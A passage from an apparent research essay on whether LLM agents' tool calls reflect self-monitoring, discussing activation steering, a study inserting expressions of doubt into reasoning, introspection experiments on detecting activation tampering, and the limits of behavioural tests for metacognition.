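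Activation directions that affect tool calling itself are easy to find. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) derived one direction from a set-up with a search engine, a calculator and Python, then tested it on six other tools. For five of them, this direction had a stronger effect than one derived from the tool's own queries.

A better confidence direction might come from giving the model problems without tools and taking the difference in activations between problems it answers consistently and problems on which its answers vary. Steering towards low confidence should then make the model use a calculator more often for arithmetic but not save files more often, since saving a file does not help with arithmetic. If the direction instead encouraged tool calls in general, both would increase.

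No experiment has yet done this with tool calls. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) came closest in *Nudgeability*, but they changed the model's text instead of its activations. They let a reasoning model work on a question, then added either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" to the end of its reasoning. The model could continue reasoning before it answered or called a tool. They tested nine open-weight models on two sets of multi-step questions. In all 18 combinations of model and question set, the models called tools more often after the sentence of doubt, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the increases were 67 and 70 points.

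The changes had little relation to whether the models could solve the questions alone. Of the decisions that changed, a median of 42 percent changed in the right direction, only 2 percentage points more than if the same number had changed at random. But this does not show that the models lacked self-monitoring, because a model that always followed the inserted sentence would by definition score no better than random, even if it normally used its own confidence well. Without an inserted sentence, the models called tools more often on questions they failed alone than on those they solved in 17 of the 18 combinations, with a median difference of 5.6 points.

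An inserted sentence expressing doubt is a textual cue, and a model may call a tool after it merely out of habit. Inserting the sentence tests that habit without changing any internal confidence signal the model may have.

Steering activations would avoid this, but it could disturb the model in other ways. Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments that tested whether models could report when researchers had added a concept to their activations. They included trials where only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. Four open-weight models often reported interference with their activations in these trials as well, so the models may only have detected that something was unusual. Steering towards low confidence might also lead to a tool call just because it makes the model's state unusual. Researchers should therefore also steer with random directions of the same size, and towards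 high confidence, which should reduce calls.

### What no behavioural test can settle

If a model passes all five tests, its tool calls depend on its own state in a way that no rule about the question explains. Perhaps a component like Carruthers's gatekeeper makes the code marker more likely when the two leading answers are close. The model's behavior would then be controlled by a first-order signal, one that concerns the answers and does not represent the model's state of mind.

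Singh and colleagues do not think such a signal is enough for introspection in the strong sense. They imagine a rule that makes a model report tampering whenever the overall size of its activations passes a threshold. The reports could be accurate even though nothing in the rule would monitor the activations as the model's own state. They compare the missing monitoring to reflection in programming, which lets a program obtain descriptions of the values in its memory and act on them, in addition to using the values as an ordinary program does.

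Self-monitoring and learned rules could produce the same tool calls, so Singh and colleagues want evidence from inside the model of a monitoring process that can be separated from the process that produces answers. Such evidence could show which mechanism a model has, but not which mechanisms count as "metacognition". Someone who reserves the word for representing mental states as mental states could accept every result and still say only that the model is good at judging when an answer is risky.
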